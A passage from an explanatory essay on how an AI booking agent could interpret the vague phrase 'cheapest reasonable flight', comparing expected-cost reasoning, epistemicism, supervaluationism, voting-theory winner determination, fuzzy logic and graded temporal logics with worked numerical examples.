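With α = 4 and C = 2, the most probable threshold is the height that about 10% of the class reaches. If men's heights follow a bell curve with an average of 178 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, that is about 187 cm. Nearby thresholds are almost as probable, so the probability that a man counts as tall rises smoothly with his height rather than jumping at 187 cm.

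The model also predicts that the threshold will change with the comparison class. *Fixing free parameters*, an online tutorial, applies it to "expensive", which it takes to mean roughly "costing more than some threshold that the context supplies". Coffee and watches then get different thresholds because their prices are distributed differently. Qing and Franke (2014) proposed a rival model that looks similar, but in theirs the threshold depends on what would make the word most useful to a speaker describing things in the class.

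Both models concern descriptions, but some of their reasoning also applies to the user's instruction. If her limit were 14 hours or more, all five flights would qualify and she could have written "the cheapest flight", so she probably added "reasonable" to exclude something. But a comparison class of flights reflects what airlines offer more than how long she is willing to travel. If airlines added a dozen 14-hour connections to Lisbon, the model's estimate of her limit would tend to rise, even though she would have no more time to travel on Thursday. Her past bookings and complaints would be better evidence of her limit.

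### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose the agent has no such evidence and treats every limit from 4 to 8 hours as equally likely. A quarter of those limits are below C's 5 hours, so C has a 25% chance of being too long. B, at 7 hours, has a 75% chance. If a flight that is too long costs the user an extra €100 in lost time and annoyance, the expected cost of each flight is its price plus €100 times the chance that it is too long.

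| Flight | Price | Chance of being too long | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €95 | 100% | €195 |
| B | €110 | 75% | €185 |
| C | €150 | 25% | €175 |
| D | €190 | 0% | €190 |
| E | €420 | 0% | €420 |

The agent books C, which saves €40 compared with D and adds €25 of risk. B would save another €40 but add another €50 of risk.

The €100 penalty is a guess, but C remains the best choice for any penalty *L* between €80 and €160. It beats B when 150 + 0.25*L* is less than 110 + 0.75*L*, which means *L* is above €80. It beats D when 150 + 0.25*L* is less than 190, which means *L* is below €160. The probabilities can be rough too. With a €100 penalty, C stays ahead as long as the chance that 5 hours is too long is under 40% and the chance that the limit falls between 5 and 7 hours is over 40%.

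B is best when the penalty is between €60 and €80, but below €60 the agent books A, even though its 14-hour journey is too long under every acceptable limit. This happens because the method treats breaking the time limit as a penalty in euros, which other savings can outweigh if it is low enough. The simplest remedy is to keep "at most 8 hours" as a hard constraint and estimate only within the borderline range.

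A flat penalty also treats ten minutes over the limit the same as six hours over. The expected overrun is 7.5 minutes for C, 67.5 minutes for B and 8 hours for A. If the user instead loses a fixed amount for each hour over, C is best at any rate between €40 and €320 an hour, and A is best only if an hour of the user's time is worth about €2.

A written limit of 5 hours would also have selected C. But it would still select C if D cost only €151, and few people would spend two more hours on a plane to save one euro. The expected-cost calculation would switch to D in that case. However, the user can't easily check the calculation, because someone who couldn't state a limit is unlikely to do better with a probability distribution and a penalty.

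### A fact to discover or a choice to make

The calculation assumes that the user has a limit the agent doesn't know, but she may not have decided on one. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, compares two questions that people are reluctant to answer: whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", and whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy. People are reluctant to answer the second because they don't know the answer, but someone who knew all the relevant facts about the glass still wouldn't want to say yes or no to the first.

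MacFarlane (2020), in *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, compares how people talk about unknown facts and borderline cases. Someone who has only a rough idea of a pole's height can say "Miguel is probably taller than that pole", but not "We should probably count Miguel as taller than that pole". If Miguel is a borderline case of a tall man, "Miguel is probably tall" sounds wrong to MacFarlane, while "We should probably count Miguel as tall" sounds fine. Epistemicism doesn't explain this, because people who can't know where a line is can still think it is probably in one place and not another. He concludes that hesitation over borderline cases is indecision about where to draw the line.

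The test depends on which sentences sound odd to the reader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the example of a speaker who calls Martha a woman, then learns that she is younger than she looks and a borderline case. He retreats to "Martha might be a woman and Martha might not be a woman", the kind of sentence MacFarlane finds odd. The entry treats the discovery as evidence that should lower the speaker's confidence, much as epistemicists would.

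*Vagueness as Indecision*, an earlier paper by MacFarlane, has a stronger example, in which eleven apples of different sizes are on a table. If someone asks for "the large one", the listener hands over the biggest, and if someone asks for "the four large ones", the biggest four. Both requests are legitimate and the apples are the same each time, so the speaker seems to have moved the boundary of "large" just by asking. An epistemicist can say that each request creates a new context with its own hidden boundary. But then the boundary largely follows the speaker's choice, and she can hardly be ignorant of it in the way she is ignorant of whether there is life on other planets.

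MacFarlane's formal version resembles the model with two unknowns. He represents what people in a conversation have agreed on as a set of pairs, each containing a way the world might be and a plan for where to draw the line. Accepting "C is reasonable" removes every pair in which C takes longer than the plan allows. If everyone knows that C takes 5 hours, accepting the sentence means planning to set the limit at 5 hours or more. The plan plays the same role as *t*, except that there is no fact about which plan is correct.

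If the user is undecided, the agent can still use the expected-cost calculation as a forecast. The 25% becomes the chance that she would decide a 5-hour journey is too long when she sees it, which is ordinary uncertainty about what someone will do. But the agent can influence her decision. If it presents C as "a reasonable option at €150", she may count 5 hours as reasonable because the agent did. Asking for her limit could also influence her, for instance if the question suggests a number.

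*Vagueness as Indecision* (Williams, 2016) explores a similar idea, linking uncertainty about borderline cases to how good a plan it would be to treat them one way or the other. Whether to count 5 hours as reasonable would then depend on what the user gains by it, including the €40. Her limit would result from weighing time against money, whereas the original request assumes that she has a limit before she looks at prices.

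Williams, in *Decision making under indeterminacy*, suggests that someone who knows that a question has no settled answer should have a range of probabilities for it instead of a single one. If the range for every borderline journey is 0 to 1, the expected cost of B is between €110 and €210 and that of C between €150 and €250, while D costs €190. The agent can't choose between the three from those figures alone.

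### Numbers without ignorance

The British philosopher Dorothy Edgington offers a middle position. She gives borderline statements numbers that behave like probabilities but don't measure anyone's ignorance. She calls them verities, which Decock and Douven (2017) describe as "degrees of closeness to clear truth". "C is reasonable" might have a verity of 0.75 and "B is reasonable" one of 0.25. B's verity would stay at 0.25 for someone who knew everything about the flight and the user. (Fuzzy logic can assign the same numbers but combines them by different rules.)

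Because verities obey the laws of probability, the verities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, and "B is reasonable or B is not reasonable" is completely true. The same laws give a solution to the sorites. Each step can be read as denying that the limit falls at that minute, so it is false only if *n* minutes is reasonable and *n* + 1 is not. With the limit spread evenly between 4 and 8 hours, 240 of the 660 steps fall in the borderline range. Each of these is 1/240 short of clear truth, and the other 420 are clearly true. The conclusion of a valid argument can fall short of clear truth by at most the sum of its premises' shortfalls. Here that sum is 1, so the conclusion can be completely false even though every step has a verity above 0.995.

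The reasoning resembles the preface paradox, in which an author believes each sentence in her book but also believes the book contains a mistake. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, asks whether the comparison supports using degrees for vague words. One difference is that a careful reader could find the author's mistake, but no amount of checking would identify the bad minute.

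Edgington doesn't explain where verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities. Decock and Douven try to explain this by representing concepts as regions in a space and deriving verities from how the concepts relate to each other. They build on work by Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee, who measured how far a vague word applies by the share of its sharpenings under which it applies. By that measure, C gets 0.75 because three-quarters of the acceptable limits include it, and this doesn't require one of those limits to be the correct but unknown one.

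Edgington suggests that her account and classical semantics, which divides sharply between true and false, could be compatible descriptions of the same phenomenon. *Verities and truth-values* rejects this, arguing that classical semantics conflicts with plausible principles about how the two are related. That conflict probably doesn't matter to an agent's designer, because the expected costs are the same whether 0.25 is a probability or a verity.

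The designer still needs to know whether a number is a verity or a probability. Suppose one flight takes exactly 6 hours, so that "reasonable" has a verity of 0.5. Another has an unreliable connection and is equally likely to take 3 hours or 14, so its probability of being reasonable is 0.5. The flat €100 penalty adds €50 to the cost of each, but the first flight is certain to be middling, while the second will be either good or terrible. An agent that records only "0.5" for both can't distinguish them, though many travellers would pay more for one than the other.

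## Acting only on what every acceptable sharpening supports

Supervaluationists start from the same acceptable limits, 4 to 8 hours. They count a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "D is reasonable" is true, because a 3-hour flight is within every acceptable limit. "A is reasonable" is false, because no acceptable limit reaches 14 hours. "C is reasonable" is true with a limit of 6 hours and false with a limit of 4, so it is neither, and supervaluationists give it no number.

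Bas van Fraassen devised the method in 1966 for sentences containing names that refer to nothing. Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) gave the classic version for vague words, and Keefe's *Theories of Vagueness* (2000) was the first book-length defence. Fine describes vagueness as "deficiency of meaning". He invents a word, "nice", with two rules: numbers above 15 are nice, and numbers below 13 are not. The rules don't cover 14, so there is no fact to know about whether it is nice, but anyone could add a rule that settles it without breaking the other two. A sharpening of "reasonable" likewise settles cases that the word's meaning leaves open.

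### A blob between pink and red

Each sharpening makes every sentence either true or false, so classical logic applies within it. A classical tautology is therefore true on every sharpening, which makes it true. For example, "C is reasonable or C is not reasonable" is true on every sharpening because the first half is true when the limit is 5 hours or more and the second half is true when the limit is shorter. Neither half is true on every sharpening.

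Fine's main argument for this arrangement concerns a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both neither true nor false. But nothing is both pink and red, so "the blob is pink and red" is false. "The blob is pink or red" is true, because the blob's colour lies within the range that the two words cover together. Fine calls such links between borderline sentences penumbral connections. They hold because anyone who moves the edge of "pink" must move the edge of "red" with it.

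The blob is a problem for any theory that computes the truth of a compound sentence from the degrees of truth of its parts. Suppose "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" each have a degree of 0.5. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" should also get 0.5, because it only repeats itself, but "the blob is pink and the blob is red" should get 0. The inputs to the rule for "and" are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so the rule has to give both sentences the same degree. Fine first makes this argument against logics with three values (true, false and indefinite) and then extends it to degrees. The argument doesn't apply to Edgington's verities, because the probability of a conjunction depends on how its parts are related as well as on their separate probabilities.

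The flights have penumbral connections too. B takes longer than C, so "if B is reasonable, C is reasonable" is true wherever the limit is set, even though both flights are borderline. *Supervaluationism and Classical Logic* (Cobreros, 2011) shows that a sentence like this is indefinite in Kleene's strong three-valued logic, using the example of two borderline babies, one a month older than the other. An agent that respects the connection can't turn down C as too long and then book B.

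### Booking without a limit

The same test applies to the flight request as a whole.

| Sentence | Limits that make it true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A is the cheapest reasonable flight | none | false |
| B is the cheapest reasonable flight | 7 to 8 hours | neither |
| C is the cheapest reasonable flight | 5 to just under 7 hours | neither |
| D is the cheapest reasonable flight | 4 to just under 5 hours | neither |
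| E is the cheapest reasonable flight | none | false |
| Some flight is the cheapest reasonable one | 4 to 8 hours | true |

The agent can discard A and E without asking the user. It still can't book a flight, because the true sentence in the last row doesn't identify one. For every limit *t* there is a flight *x* that wins (∀*t* ∃*x*), but the agent needs one flight *x* that wins for every limit *t* (∃*x* ∀*t*).

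Suppose B and C sell out. D is then the cheapest reasonable flight under every limit from 4 to 8 hours, so the agent can pay €190 for it without learning what the user meant by "reasonable". If only one of B and C sells out, the other and D both remain candidates. If D sells out instead, E becomes a candidate again because it is then the only flight that meets a limit of 4 hours, so the agent should rule E out only while D is on sale.

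Two searches are enough to tell whether the agent can book, even though there are infinitely many possible limits between 4 and 8 hours. The agent looks for the cheapest flight with a limit of 4 hours, then with a limit of 8. If both searches return the same flight, it is the cheapest at every limit in between, because it takes no more than 4 hours and no flight of up to 8 hours is cheaper. If they return different flights, as they do with D and B in the full table, the agent has to try the durations in between to find that C can also be the cheapest.

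Engineers face the same task when a specification contains an unknown parameter and they have to show that a design meets it for every value in a range. For example, with the speeds and other figures used earlier, the formula for the safe distance between two cars reduces to 81.5 − 200/*B* metres, where *B* is the front car's hardest braking. If *B* could be anything from 5 to 8, a gap of 60 metres is always safe, a gap of 40 metres is never safe, and a gap of 50 metres is safe only if *B* is below about 6.3. The required gap grows with *B*, so testing *B* = 8 is enough to prove that 60 metres is safe for the whole range.

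### Necessary and possible winners

Computer scientists developed a close counterpart of this reasoning for elections. In 2005, Konczak and Lang, in *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*, asked who can still win when voters have ranked only some of the candidates. A completion fills in every voter's ranking in a way that agrees with what the voter has already said. A necessary winner is a candidate who wins in every completion, and a possible winner is one who wins in at least one. In these terms B, C and D are possible winners, and there is no necessary winner until B and C sell out. Learning more about the voters can only remove possible winners and add necessary ones. (A flight selling out is different, because it changes the list of candidates, which is how E could come back.)

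Konczak and Lang distinguish a voter who has a full ranking that nobody knows yet from one who refuses to compare some candidates. They think their method suits the unknown ranking better. Supervaluationists use the same calculation when there is nothing further to know, so an agent can run it without deciding whether its user has a precise but unknown limit.

*Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge*, a 2020 survey by Lang, gives an example with three voters and candidates *a*, *b* and *c*. The candidate with the most first places wins, and ties go to *b*, then *a*, then *c*. Voter 1 has said only that *a* is her favourite. Voter 2 has said only that he prefers *b* to *a*. Voter 3 has ranked *c* first, *a* second and *b* third. If voter 2's favourite is *c*, then *c* wins with two first places. If it is *b*, all three candidates tie and *b* wins. So *b* and *c* are possible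 winners, and there is no necessary winner. If voter 2 adds that he prefers *a* to *c*, his favourite must be *b*, and *b* becomes the necessary winner. Voter 1 never has to say how she ranks *b* and *c*, because the answer would not affect the result.

Lang also applies the idea to elections where the votes are known but part of the voting rule is not, such as the number of points for second place. This case is closer to the flight request, where the agent knows every price and duration and is missing only the limit.

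Finding these winners can take a lot of computing, because the number of completions grows exponentially. A single voter who has said nothing about ten candidates leaves more than 3.6 million possible rankings. For rules that award points by rank, Konczak and Lang proposed a shortcut that tests whether a candidate can win by comparing the candidate's best possible score with each rival's worst. Xia and Conitzer (2014), in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, reported a mistake in the proof.

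One of Konczak and Lang's own examples shows how the shortcut goes wrong. Three voters rank four candidates under the Borda rule, which gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in order of rank. One voter puts *w* first and *z* last but hasn't ordered *x* and *y*. The other two rank *y* above *x* above *w* and haven't placed *z*. The shortcut lists *x* as a possible winner because *x* can score as much as 6 and *y* as little as 5. But *x* reaches 6 only if the last two voters both put *z* below *x*. Both then rank *y* first, and *y* scores 7. *x* finishes behind *y* in every completion. The shortcut treats the two scores as independent although the same rankings determine both, much as a degree theorist's rule for "and" treats "pink" and "red" as independent.

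Xia and Conitzer worked out how hard the two problems are for the most common voting rules. In the table, "fast" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the election. "NP-complete" problems are at least as hard as any problem whose "yes" answers a computer can check fast, and "coNP-complete" problems are the equivalent for "no" answers.

| Voting rule | Finding possible winners | Finding necessary winners |
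|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places) | fast | fast |
| Veto (fewest last places) | fast | fast |
| Borda (points by rank) | NP-complete | fast |
| Maximin (best result against the toughest rival) | NP-complete | fast |
| Copeland (most head-to-head victories) | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Single transferable vote (the weakest candidate drops out each round) | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

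Under the Borda rule, it is easier to tell whether the election is already decided than to list everyone who could still win. This helps an agent, which needs only a necessary winner to act. Xia and Conitzer also point out that deciding when to stop questioning voters is the same problem as finding a necessary winner. Finding possible winners under Borda remains NP-complete even if each voter leaves at most four pairs of candidates undecided. But both problems can be solved quickly under any rule that is itself quick to apply, if the number of candidates is fixed and every vote counts equally.

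An agent has little to compute when one user uses one vague word. The problem gets harder when several people travel together, or when one request contains several vague words and the agent has to consider every combination of their sharpenings. In *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information*, Shachnai, Shavitt and Wiese (2025) studied voters who prefer the candidate closest to their own position, when the organisers know only a range for that position. A possible winner is a candidate who would win for at least one choice of positions within those ranges. If positions lie on a single line, finding possible winners is fast for rules that give points to a fixed number of top candidates, as the Eurovision Song Contest does. With two or more dimensions, the problem can be NP-complete even for a rule that gives one point to each voter's top three. For these harder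 cases, Shachnai and colleagues found a method that stays practical as voters are added, provided there are few candidates.

### Objections, and Keefe's replies

The supervaluationist solution to the sorites requires accepting a strange sentence: "there is a number *n* such that a journey of *n* minutes is reasonable and one of *n* + 1 minutes is not". The sentence is true on every sharpening, but no particular *n* makes it true on all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the "ontological honesty" of asserting this sentence and then adding that there is, of course, no sharp threshold.

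Fine defends such sentences by comparing vagueness with ambiguity. Suppose John has gone to the river to fish. "John went to the bank or John did not go to the bank" is true whichever kind of bank we mean, provided we mean the same kind throughout, even though each half is false on one of the two meanings. Keefe likewise insists that an existential sentence can be true without a true instance. According to Weatherson's *Review of "Theories of Vagueness"* (2003), she adds that people may be unwilling to assert the sentence for pragmatic reasons even though it is true. These defences make the view consistent, but the sentence still sounds like an admission that there is a sharp boundary. This oddity is less worrying for an agent, because it can spend money only on a particular flight.

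Supervaluationists must also give up the principle that "C is reasonable" is true if and only if C is reasonable. Together with "C is reasonable or C is not reasonable", the principle would imply that one half of that sentence is true. Keefe replies that the usual arguments for the principle are circular, because they assume that every sentence is true or false. She keeps something close to it by allowing anyone to infer "'C is reasonable' is true" from "C is reasonable", and the reverse.

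A more technical objection is that conditional proof, a rule of classical logic, fails once the word "definitely" is added. "C is definitely reasonable" means that C is reasonable on every acceptable limit. On the usual supervaluationist account, an argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. "C is reasonable, therefore C is definitely reasonable" is then valid, because the premise is true only if every acceptable limit admits C. Conditional proof would turn this valid argument into a true sentence, "if C is reasonable, C is definitely reasonable". But with a limit of 6 hours, the first half of that sentence is true and the second half is false, because limits below 5 hours exclude C.

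Other familiar rules fail in the same way. Contraposition would let an agent go from "C is not definitely reasonable" to "C is not reasonable". The agent would then reject every borderline flight and always book D, which is too strict for a user who would happily accept 5 hours. Cobreros quotes Williamson's complaint that supervaluationism "invalidates our natural mode of deductive thinking".

Keefe answers that these failures arise only with "definitely" and similar expressions, and that they are to be expected on any view that doesn't treat vagueness as ignorance. She proposes revised rules. If a conclusion *q* follows from "C is reasonable", her version of conditional proof allows only "if C is *definitely* reasonable, then *q*". Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, and Weatherson both object that the revised rules alone are too weak to prove even "if *p*, then *p*". Keefe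 can keep the classical rules for sentences without "definitely" and use the new ones elsewhere, but Varzi doubts that this will work and thinks it would be ugly if it did. Cobreros is more hopeful, and shows that deductions can keep their classical form except for a single step. Delia Graff Fara argues, against Keefe, that similar failures occur even without words like "definitely".

Varzi prefers to change the definition of validity. He would test an argument on each sharpening separately and call it valid if no sharpening makes the premises true and the conclusion false. This keeps all the classical rules but loses the step from "reasonable" to "definitely reasonable". The change suits a program well, because the program can use ordinary logic to do all its reasoning with one limit before trying the next, then compare the results at the end.

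Someone also has to say which sharpenings are acceptable. Varzi notes that the philosopher Michael Dummett called this the "hard work". According to Weatherson, Keefe says little about it except that acceptable sharpenings must respect penumbral connections and that "acceptable" is itself vague. Keefe criticises epistemicists for having no theory of how a word gets its exact boundary, but Weatherson replies that supervaluationists have no theory of how a word gets its range of boundaries either.

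For an agent, a range that is too narrow is usually worse than one that is too wide. Suppose its designer allows only limits from 5 to 6 hours. C wins under all of them, so the agent books it without asking, even for a user who would have refused anything over 4 hours. If the designer instead allows limits up to 14 hours, A could also win, and the agent holds back more often than it needs to. Sometimes the exact range makes no difference. Once B and C have sold out, D wins under every limit from 3 hours to just under 14, so people who disagree about whether "reasonable" stops at 6, 8 or 10 hours can still agree on the booking.

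But while all five flights are on sale, the view gives the agent no way to choose among B, C and D. It also treats "B is reasonable" and "C is reasonable" alike, as neither true nor false, although C meets many more of the acceptable limits than B does. Lang describes how researchers handle an election with too many possible winners. They calculate the share of completions in which each candidate wins. By that measure, C wins on half of the range, and B and D on a quarter each. But this weights all limits in the range equally, and the word "reasonable" doesn't imply that a limit of 8 hours is as good a reading as a limit of 6.

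## Letting truth come in degrees: fuzzy logic and graded checking

Flight C takes 5 hours and flight B takes 7, so C is plainly more reasonable. Degree theorists take this to mean that "C is reasonable" is truer than "B is reasonable", and they measure how true a statement is with a number from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true).

In *Fuzzy Sets* (1965), Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, extended the ordinary set, which either contains something or doesn't, to the fuzzy set, whose membership function gives each thing a degree of membership between 0 and 1. For "reasonable", the simplest function that fits the acceptable limits stays at 1 up to 4 hours, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 8 hours. A journey of *h* hours between those limits gets (8 − *h*)/4. C then gets 0.75 and B gets 0.25, the same numbers as Edgington's verities.

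### A slope instead of a boundary

In *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008), the philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that the need for degrees follows from what vagueness is. On his definition, a word is vague if cases that are very close in the relevant respects are also very close in how truly the word applies to them. A journey of 5 hours and one of 5 hours and 1 minute are very close. If every statement is either true or false, two statements can be very close in truth only if they have the same truth value. One extra minute could then never change the truth value, and the sorites argument would succeed. With degrees, the two statements can differ slightly in truth. On the slope for "reasonable", each extra minute lowers the degree of truth by only 1/240, which is why the user finds it silly to accept one of these journeys and refuse the other.

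Degree theorists use different rules for "if", and the rule determines how true each step of the sorites is. In the table, *a* is the degree of truth of the first half of the step and *b* is the slightly lower degree of the second half.

| Rule for "if" | Degree of the step | From 360 to 361 minutes | From 479 to 480 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − *a* + *b* | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goguen | *b*/*a* | 0.992 | 0 |
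| Smith | the larger of 1 − *a* and *b* | 0.5 | 0.996 |

The first rule comes from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz. It gives the same result for the sorites as Edgington's verities, because the tiny shortfalls of the borderline steps add up. In *The Logic of Inexact Concepts* (1969), the computer scientist Joseph Goguen instead multiplied degrees along the chain, so many nearly true steps can lead to something nearly false. His rule suits a curve that drops by the same percentage every minute. On a straight slope, it makes the last borderline step wholly false, which is the kind of sharp break that degree theorists want to avoid.

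Smith's rule makes the steps near 6 hours only half true. He counts an argument as valid if premises that are all more than half true guarantee a conclusion that is at least half true. Exactly the classically valid arguments pass this test, so the sorites is valid. But its general premise is only as true as its least true step, which is true to degree 0.5, so nobody has to accept it. Smith thinks people do accept it because they confuse it with the harmless principle that one minute makes very little difference.

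The slope also has sharp boundaries. A journey of 240 minutes counts as wholly reasonable and one of 241 does not, though nobody could say why the decline should start there. Degree theorists can reply that exactly where it starts matters little, since the two journeys score 1 and 0.996.

### Three kinds of "and"

The user asked for the cheapest reasonable flight, but so far only "reasonable" has a slope. In *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment* (1970), the mathematician Richard Bellman and Zadeh proposed treating both goals and constraints as fuzzy sets of options. The best decision is the option that belongs to all of these sets to the highest degree. "Cheapest" therefore becomes "cheap", which needs its own slope. We can set it to 1 for prices up to €100, 0 for prices of €300 or more, and (300 − *p*)/200 for a price of *p* euros in between.

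The agent can now calculate how true it is that a flight is reasonable and cheap. If a statement has degree *a*, its negation has degree 1 − *a*. "And" has three standard rules. The minimum rule takes the smaller of the two degrees, the product rule multiplies them, and Łukasiewicz's rule adds them and subtracts 1, replacing any negative result with 0.

| Flight | Reasonable | Cheap | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
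|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.75** | **0.56** | 0.50 |
| D | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.55** |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C ranks first under the minimum and the product, while D ranks first under Łukasiewicz's rule. The programmer's choice of rule for "and" could therefore make the user pay €40 more.

The rules disagree because they combine shortfalls differently. Under the minimum, only the worst shortfall counts, so C's two shortfalls of 0.25 lower its score no more than one would. Łukasiewicz's rule adds them up, which gives C a total shortfall of 0.5 against D's 0.45. The product falls between the other two. Here it narrowly favors C, which would lose to D if it cost €154 instead of €150.

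The minimum counts only the worst shortfall, which can give silly results. If D cost only €151, the minimum would still select C, by 0.75 to 0.745, as would a fixed 5-hour limit. The product and Łukasiewicz's rule would switch the choice to D, but they count a repeated requirement twice. If the user and her employer's travel policy both require a reasonable journey, C's score for reasonableness falls from 0.75 to 0.56 under the product and to 0.50 under Łukasiewicz's rule, but stays at 0.75 under the minimum.

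The rules also give different values for contradictions. For a journey of exactly 6 hours, "reasonable and not reasonable" is 0.5 true by the minimum, 0.25 true by the product and wholly false by Łukasiewicz's rule. No rule of this kind can respect every penumbral connection, because it uses only the degrees of truth of the two parts.

All three rules are t-norms, operations that mathematicians use for "and" with degrees. In a t-norm the order and grouping of the inputs don't matter, raising an input never lowers the result, and combining a degree with 1 leaves it unchanged. In the 1990s the Czech logician Petr Hájek developed a basic logic that covers what all continuous t-norms have in common, and a stronger logic for each of the three. In these logics the rule for "and" also determines the rule for "if". Łukasiewicz's "and" determines his "if", and the product determines Goguen's "if",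 so a designer who picks a way of scoring flights also picks an answer to the sorites.

The choice of slopes affects the result as much as the choice of rules. If the degree of "cheap" fell to 0 at €400 instead of €300, C would be cheap to degree 0.83 and D to degree 0.70, and D would score highest under the product rule. The request gives no reason to prefer €300 to €400.

Replacing "cheapest" with "cheap" also changes the request, because the user asked the agent to discard the unreasonable flights first and then look only at price. An agent could keep that order by accepting only flights that are reasonable to a degree of at least 0.7 and then booking the cheapest of them, which would be C. But a journey is reasonable to that degree exactly when it takes no more than 5 hours and 12 minutes, so this agent still uses a fixed limit.

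### Grading behaviour over time

Some requests concern events over time, such as "tell me as early as possible if the flight is delayed". *RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, 2009) proposes a language for requirements that software may loosen when conditions turn bad. An engineer first identifies the requirements that the system must always meet. These are called invariants and stay as they are. The engineer can loosen the others with phrases such as "as early as possible", "as close as possible to" or "as few as possible", and records which sensors will detect the relevant conditions and which other requirements the change affects.

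In their example, an office synchronises the business contacts on Alice's phones and computer every 30 minutes while she is in the room. A broken network can make this impossible, so the relaxed requirement is to synchronise "as close as possible to" 30-minute intervals. The engineer doesn't have to list every acceptable fallback in advance, so the system can find one that nobody thought of.

A fuzzy temporal logic gives these phrases a formal meaning by assigning durations a membership function. The function for "roughly 2" is a triangle that rises from 0 at 1.5 to 1 at 2 and falls back to 0 at 2.5. "As early as possible" means after a fuzzy delay whose membership is 1 at no delay and falls continuously without reaching 0, so a late message still satisfies the requirement a little. Whittle and colleagues argue that probabilities wouldn't be enough here. A probability can express how likely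 the message is to arrive within a certain time, but fuzzy logic can also leave that time inexact.

The definition doesn't specify how fast the curve falls. If membership after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/10), a 5-minute delay scores 0.61. If it is e^(−*t*/60), the same delay scores 0.92. Both curves fit the definition, so someone still has to decide how much a delay matters.

The language suits the rest of the flight request fairly well. "Arrive before 14:00" would be an invariant, and "don't bother the hosts" could become "send the hosts as few messages as possible". Sending no messages would score 1 and sending a single message slightly less, so the agent could still write to them if the user were running late. But the score depends only on the number of messages, so a phone call at midnight would lower it as much as a short email.

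Engineers who want a guarantee before they release a system use model checking, in which a program examines every possible run of a model of the system. They often write the requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "next" to ordinary logic. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Formally Reasoning About Quality*, extended LTL so that a formula gets a value from 0 to 1 instead of true or false. They call the extension LTL[F], where F is a set of functions that the designer supplies for combining values. One of their formulas is

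always (request → ¾ · grant + ¼ · next grant).

It expresses the wish that the system grant each request at once and keep the grant in place for a second step. A request scores 1 if the grant lasts for both steps, 3/4 if it comes at once but lasts only one step, 1/4 if it comes a step late, and 0 if it comes at neither step. "Always" takes the lowest score in the run, and the system gets the score of its worst run.

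Almagor and colleagues showed that a program can compute this score in polynomial space, meaning that its memory use grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The result assumes that the designer's functions are no harder to compute than that. Checking ordinary LTL is in the same complexity class, PSPACE. A formula of length *n* has at most 2ⁿ possible values, so the program can search through them one threshold at a time.

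They also proved that for any LTL[F] formula and any set of values, some ordinary LTL formula is true exactly when the LTL[F] formula's value is in that set, although the ordinary formula may be exponentially longer. For example, suppose the grant formula must score at least 0.7. Its only possible values are 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1, so it must score 3/4 or 1, which happens exactly when the system grants every request immediately. The ordinary formula "always (request → grant)" states the same condition. Degrees make it easier to write many such conditions together, but each threshold still separates passing from failing exactly.

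A second logic in the same paper handles delay. The designer attaches a discounting function to "eventually", such as one that multiplies the score by 0.9 for every step of waiting. The function supplies the curve that RELAX leaves open. A reply after three steps scores 0.73 and a reply after four scores 0.66, so a score of at least 0.7 means a reply within three steps. With exponential discounting like this, checking a system against a threshold is still no harder than for ordinary LTL. But if the designer also uses averages, as the grant formula does, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer in every case.

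*Robust Computation Tree Logic* (2022) criticises LTL[F] for making designers supply their own functions, and Almagor and colleagues for not saying why the minimum is the right "and" for measuring quality. The second point matters in the flight example, where another rule for "and" would have chosen D.

### Measuring the margin

In signal temporal logic, which engineers use for measured quantities such as speed and distance, formulas are still true or false, but each also has a robustness value, which measures how far the signal is from changing the verdict. Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler gave a standard definition of this value in 2010. The robustness of "the gap is at least 56.5 metres" is the gap minus 56.5. "And" and "always" take the minimum, "or" and "eventually" take the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign.

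For example, a car records the gap to the car in front once a second.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (metres) | 62 | 59 | 58 | 60 | 64 |
| Gap minus 56.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

"The gap is always at least 56.5 metres" has a robustness of 1.5. "The gap eventually reaches 63 metres" has a robustness of 1, because the largest gap is 64 metres. The two requirements together also have a robustness of 1. "The gap is always at least 60 metres" has a robustness of −2, which means the car broke it. With a robustness of 1.5, every reading could be wrong by any amount less than 1.5 metres and the verdict would still hold. This is useful when sensors are noisy, and an engineer can search for the run with the lowest robustness to find where a design is most likely to fail.

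Changing the units can change the size of the robustness but not its sign. If the car also keeps below its speed limit by 0.5 metres per second, the combined robustness of the first gap requirement and the speed requirement is 0.5. In kilometres per hour, the speed margin is 1.8 and the combined robustness becomes 1.5. Engineers therefore have to decide how many metres should count as much as one kilometre per hour, much as the fuzzy calculation required weighing hours against euros.

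Robustness measures how far a flight is from the limit, which is different from a degree of truth. With a limit of 5 hours, D has a robustness of 2 hours, B has −2 hours and C has 0. The limit is as sharp as before, and robustness doesn't help decide where to set it.

### What "at least 0.7" guarantees

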